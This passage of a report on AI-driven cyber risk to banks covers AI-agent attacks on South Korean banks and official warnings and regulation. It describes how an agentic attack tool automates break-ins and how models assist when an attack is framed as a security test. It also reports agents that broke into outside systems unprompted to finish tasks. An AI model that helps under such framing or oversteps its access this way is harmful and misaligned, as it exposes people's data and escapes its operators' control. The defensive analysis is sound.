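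The bank says it reached the vendor before any model was trained on the data. This matters because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data to other users. But the customers' details had left the bank, including dates of birth, which customers can't change.

WSGR suggested several controls that would act at different points:

- **A written policy** tells employees which tools and data they may use. It can deter a careful employee, but it can't stop an upload.
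- **An approved AI tool** gives employees a safer way to do the same work. WSGR presumed that the employee wanted to save time, and someone with that motive might have used it.
- **Blocking public AI sites** works on the bank's network, but not if the employee has already moved the file to a personal phone or laptop.
- **Data loss prevention** software inspects files and text as they leave the bank's computers. It can recognise Social Security numbers and block an upload, even to an application nobody at the bank has heard of.

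Data loss prevention is the control most likely to have stopped this leak, because Social Security numbers follow a pattern that software can easily recognise. It would have to cover email, USB drives and remote access as well as websites, since the filing doesn't identify the device the employee used. It would still miss an employee who photographed the screen, though photographing thousands of records would be slow.

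Bowman's advice on tighter access could also have limited the damage. An employee may need to open individual customer records but not export a whole list. The imaginary bank could turn off bulk exports for most staff this week, and give them an approved AI tool before they look for one themselves.

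## October to December 2026: attacks rise after the warning

On September 30, the second day of the Denver workshop, news emerged that hackers had broken into several South Korean banks. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) described the break-ins as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Over the next ten weeks, British and American agencies reported similar attacks on many other kinds of organisation.

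### Break-ins at South Korean banks

Within a week, hackers had breached at least seven financial firms and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank lost details of about 25,000 customers, including names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Two other large banks found signs of attempted attacks but no leaks.

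Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an AI program that tests an organisation's defences by trying to break in. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, thought people alone could hardly have attacked so many firms in a few days. The security firm CrowdStrike said the attacker had used ARTEX with AI models from three companies and was possibly a Chinese speaker who was after money (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

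AI therefore very likely did part of the work, but it is unclear how much a person did. The evidence also doesn't point to the Chinese government, because anyone can download the Chinese tool and several of the Chinese models, as Lim pointed out.

The attackers got in through supporting networks, which banks protect less well than their core systems. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University thought this was why the damage was fairly small. He also thought the attackers might have been testing the banks before a larger attack.

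The official count kept rising, as Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, and The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reported:

| Date in 2026 | Financial firms affected | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | At least 7 | At least 68,000 people |
| October 14 | 16 | About 100,000 records |
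| November 5 | 37 | More than 470,000 records |

The November count covers every data leak since September 30, and The Korea Times doesn't say how many involved AI. Most of the later victims weren't banks. The number of affected commercial banks stayed at four, and that of savings banks rose from four to five.

Thieves also took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some of the smaller firms, or roughly $20,000 per affected firm. The money belonged to the firms, not their customers.

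South Korea's Financial Services Commission said in October that the stolen data included names and national identification numbers, but in November it said the data included neither. The October account is more believable, at least about names, because Shinhan itself reported losing them.

By October 8, regulators had checked 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23%. Common problems were missing patches, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support, weak login checks and permissions on external systems, and no round-the-clock monitoring. Bowman's list covers all of these except the monitoring. Park doesn't say whether the hacked firms were among the 130, so the inspection only suggests that neglecting these basics let the attackers in.

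Shin Jin-chang, a senior official at the commission, found it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed basic requirements "despite repeated calls" for better controls. Regulators had already warned them after earlier incidents, including a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025. Bowman also called for better controls in her speech, and the Korean case suggests that such calls may not be enough. American banks may do better than the Korean firms, but the OCC, the FDIC and the Fed don't publish a comparable count.

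South Korean banks responded more visibly after politicians got involved. Lee (2026) reported in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* that the heads of five large banks apologised or promised stronger security when lawmakers questioned them on October 19. Hana's chief executive said the bank would spend more on security, hire more staff and adopt AI-based defences.

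### A hacking tool anyone can download

The FBI explained how ARTEX works in a November 13 alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary language. The program then divides the work among several AI agents, which look for the target's systems, search them for weaknesses and try to get in. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect one. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and fairly cheap, and which apparently assist with an attack if the user describes it as a security test.

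The developer of ARTEX published the program in July 2026, said he meant it for authorised testing, and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse. By then many people had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), summarising a report by The Hacker News, cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet up to November 24. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is smaller.

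According to the FBI, some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The hypothetical $400 million bank has nobody on duty for about 15 hours overnight, so an attacker that fast could gain access before staff return.

ARTEX is also good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. At a small bank, that could be a forgotten loan application page that a marketing firm set up years ago. The inventory Bowman asked for won't include that page if it lists only the bank's laptops and servers.

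Attackers also targeted suppliers. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that Microsoft had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for using ARTEX against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI said the attackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts further down the supply chain, but didn't say how many attempts succeeded. A bank that pays an outside firm to manage its laptops could easily be a customer in such a chain without knowing it.

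Greig also described two findings from Amazon. In one campaign, thieves stole login keys for AI models and used them to run an AI that searched for more keys, so their victims paid for the attack. In another, criminals used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank that lets people open accounts by video could be fooled the same way, and none of the four measures Bao attributed to Bowman would detect the deepfakes.

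### Britain's "marked rise"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on November 24. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It identified ARTEX as the main tool and named five others. Attackers combined these tools with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

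The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run, but they gave a typical attacker no new ability. An attacker with one could find a forgotten access key within minutes that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

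This is the strongest official support for Bowman's approach, but the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. It said that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future tools might not be. If a quieter attacker has already used a zero-day against a bank, the agency's evidence may not include that attack.

"Can prevent" also means that the practice works if an organisation follows it everywhere, and AI agents, which don't tire, are good at finding places where it isn't followed.

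Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks grow in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. This seems to conflict with the NCSC's later statement that the rise began in September, but the two statements may be about different things. Software makers were fixing newly discovered flaws in huge numbers, including over a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, while many attackers were using exposed keys and other old mistakes.

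If the autumn's attackers mostly exploited old mistakes, a bank with three IT staff would probably benefit more from a week spent closing unused accounts and pages than from a week spent patching well-protected machines faster. The staff will still need to patch faster as stronger AI models spread.

Martin's November 24 report gives no figure for the rise. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate.

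Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes attacks without it and covers all kinds of organisations. One break-in at a supplier can also add dozens of reports to the count, because each affected customer may file its own. Attacks clearly rose sharply, but the increase may have been less than eightfold. Greig wrote that ARTEX had also been implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions.

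### The FBI's December warning

On December 5, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. Like the OCC, the FBI now calls AI "super intelligence". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It described ARTEX as one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". ThreatRoundup noted that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

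Some of the advice repeats Bowman's. The FBI wants organisations to list everything they have on the internet, including old services and supplier portals, and to keep administrators' controls off the public internet. It also goes further than the press accounts of her speech:

- Security software should cut off an infected machine or cancel a stolen login automatically, and people should review the decision afterwards.
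- Programs that log in to other programs should use temporary credentials with narrow permissions, because attackers are stealing permanent ones.
- An AI tool that reads emails or invoices from outside must not make payments, alter records or change settings unless a person approves.
- Organisations should test their own networks automatically, since an annual test by people says little about an attacker that never stops.

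The third piece of advice is the easiest for a small bank to follow, because the bank only has to decide what its AI tools may do and needs no new product. The first is the most valuable overnight, but a false alarm could disconnect a branch on a Friday afternoon. The bank should therefore decide in advance which machines the software may cut off.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI also published a list of 102 internet addresses linked to attacks. Banks can search their old records for these addresses to look for signs of a break-in. The list is less useful for permanent blocking, because attackers change addresses and innocent customers may later get the old ones. The FBI told organisations to check an address before blocking it.

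The FBI also says that AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor faults to gain control, so organisations shouldn't simply fix faults in order of severity. An examiner who judges each fault separately under the OCC and FDIC's August rule might record three minor faults as observations, which the bank is free to ignore, even though together the faults let an attacker take over the network.

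### No confirmed AI attack on an American bank

By early December, no US authority had publicly attributed a successful attack on a named American bank to AI. The FBI's November alert listed financial services among the targeted industries, but the financial victims it named were South Korean. According to ThreatRoundup, the December warning named no victims.

Several large American banks had outages on November 16, three days after the first FBI alert, and some people wondered whether the two were connected. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported the next day that officials had not linked the outages to ARTEX, AI or any cyberattack. Banks have had outages for decades, so the timing alone is very weak evidence of a connection.

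The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Banks don't have to publish every attack, and their reports to regulators under the 36-hour rule are confidential. Investigators may also be unable to tell an AI agent from a fast human attacker with good scripts. The CB Financial leak in May came from an employee's use of an AI app, not an AI attack.

The South Korean cases are the best evidence of what might happen to American banks. They suggest that an early attack could expose thousands of customers' records through a neglected system, without stopping payments or emptying accounts. But community banks depend on shared suppliers, so an attack through a core provider could have quite different effects.

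### Agents that attacked without instructions

Some AI agents broke into outside systems during the year although nobody had told them to. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australian officials said that OpenAI agents had also broken into a database of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), though not all of these were attacks on outsiders.

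Kramarz (2026) concluded in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, a post for Cisco's security research group, that organisations should prepare for such agents before an incident. These agents may just be working around an obstacle to finish a task, and may have no information about whose system they have entered.

Bank security staff were already thinking about the threat from AI agents when Bowman spoke. On September 14, *11 ways banks can counter the threat of AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) cited recent analyses which found that agents without a malicious purpose could launch attacks unprompted. Eight days later, *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) described why banks had to defend themselves as agents became faster, more inventive and better at working together. If a bank blocks one agent in a swarm, others may continue the attack.

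Most of Bowman's measures work the same way against accidental break-ins as against criminal ones, but how the bank finds out and whom it calls will differ. A company whose agent broke in by accident can switch the agent off, check its records and tell the bank what data the agent took, while a criminal won't do any of this.

That only helps if the company gets in touch quickly. Smalley reported that OpenAI waited several weeks to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public email address. An OpenAI executive apologised to Australia's parliament on October 6, and the company now requires quick notice to any organisation its agents breach. It cited a later case in which it gave notice within 48 hours.

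No American banking rule would require this of a company that doesn't supply the bank, because the 2021 incident rule covers only banks and their service providers. A small bank could publish a security contact address and have someone check it every day, because a warning sent to the mortgage enquiries address could easily go unread for a week.

### Bowman and Barr in November

Bowman returned to the subject in early November. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Board Gov. Michelle Bowman Flags Bank Cyber Risks* (2026), a very short report dated November 8, she called cybersecurity, including defence against attacks that involve AI, a major concern for banks. She urged law enforcement and other government agencies to coordinate and close the routes fraudsters use.

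This fills a small gap in the Denver speech, where most of the tasks were for banks. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment, but only the authorities can arrest the people behind it or shut down the accounts and phone numbers they use across many institutions. The report doesn't mention a deadline, a new programme or the South Korean banks.

Barr's speech in Milan on November 16 ranged much more widely. He told the audience it was his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. The Fed had just published its Financial Stability Report, in which 87% of the people it surveyed named AI as an important risk to the financial system. That figure doesn't measure concern about cyberattacks alone, because the respondents were also worried about how companies finance AI and about a fall in share prices, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

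Barr described several ways in which AI could spread trouble from one firm or market to others:

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that traders may come to rely on a few AI models trained on much the same data. If bad news leads all the models to recommend selling, prices fall further than they would if traders disagreed. Barr also worried that trading programs that learn by themselves might work out how to manipulate a market.

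AI agents could make bank runs faster. A customer could tell an agent to keep her savings wherever they earn the most or seem safest, and the agent would move the money as soon as it found a better rate or a worrying rumour. If thousands of agents did this at the same time, a bank could lose deposits within minutes, before its managers or supervisors had met to discuss it.

**Unclear authority.** A bank may be unable to tell whether a customer really authorised an agent that tries to act in her account.

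**Hidden debts** are the channel least related to cybersecurity. AI companies have more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), and complicated financing can make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

Fast withdrawals could leave a small bank short of cash. Suppose it has $350 million in deposits and $35 million in cash. If AI agents move 12% of the deposits in an hour, $42 million leaves and the bank is $7 million short. It could borrow that from the Fed or sell bonds, but someone has to be there to arrange it. Deposit insurance helps less than usual, since it gives no reason to keep money at the bank when an agent is set to move it for a better interest rate.

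A cyberattack might start such a run. Customers of the attacked bank probably couldn't withdraw money online while its systems were down, but agents might pull deposits from other banks that use the same core provider. This is speculative, because few people let an agent move their savings yet.

Reports of Barr's speech differ on unauthorised actions by AI agents. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, says that large banks have already found agents attempting such actions in customers' accounts. Reuters says only that banks may be unable to confirm whether the customer gave permission. Reuters quotes Barr directly on this point, so its version is safer to rely on.

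Barr wanted banks to check that the customer had agreed to the specific action, and wanted technical limits on what agents can do. Bowman's stronger logins can't confirm that agreement, because a security key proves only that the customer was there when she logged in. It can't show whether she approved a transfer her agent made ten minutes later.

Bowman talks mostly about fraud and what an individual bank should do to keep criminals out, while Barr spends more time on the wider effects of AI, including on people who have no role in bank security. Barr spoke about jobs on the day of Bowman's Denver speech. According to *Barr* (Campbell, 2026), he saw no material effect of AI on the labour market yet but wanted governments and businesses to prepare. On November 12, four days before Milan, he gave another speech, on AI and inequality (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and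 inequality*, 2026).

Bowman and Barr focused on different problems partly because of their jobs. Bowman runs supervision and has to tell banks what examiners expect, while Barr no longer runs it and can take up longer-term questions. Bowman's advice was more useful to community banks in autumn 2026 because attackers were already using forgotten systems and weak logins. But a small bank that lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts will need an answer to Barr's question about consent, probably from its online banking supplier.

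### Regulators after the attacks

South Korea acted fastest. Its Financial Services Commission said in November that it would check security at 580 financial firms by the end of that month and hold chief executives responsible for serious failures. Officials were also considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use more AI in their defences. The added connections may also give attackers a way in.

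In the United States, the OCC and FDIC's August rule took effect on November 2 as planned, and the OCC's AI framework for examiners followed two days later. At the start of December, CISA issued guidance on AI attack tools. ThreatRoundup reported that CISA had by then responded to incidents at federal, state and local agencies and at critical infrastructure operators.

None of these American steps turned Bowman's list into a requirement for community banks. The Fed could find out how many of them follow the list by checking a few hundred banks for missing patches, weak logins and unwatched systems, as South Korea did in October. It could publish the totals without naming any bank.
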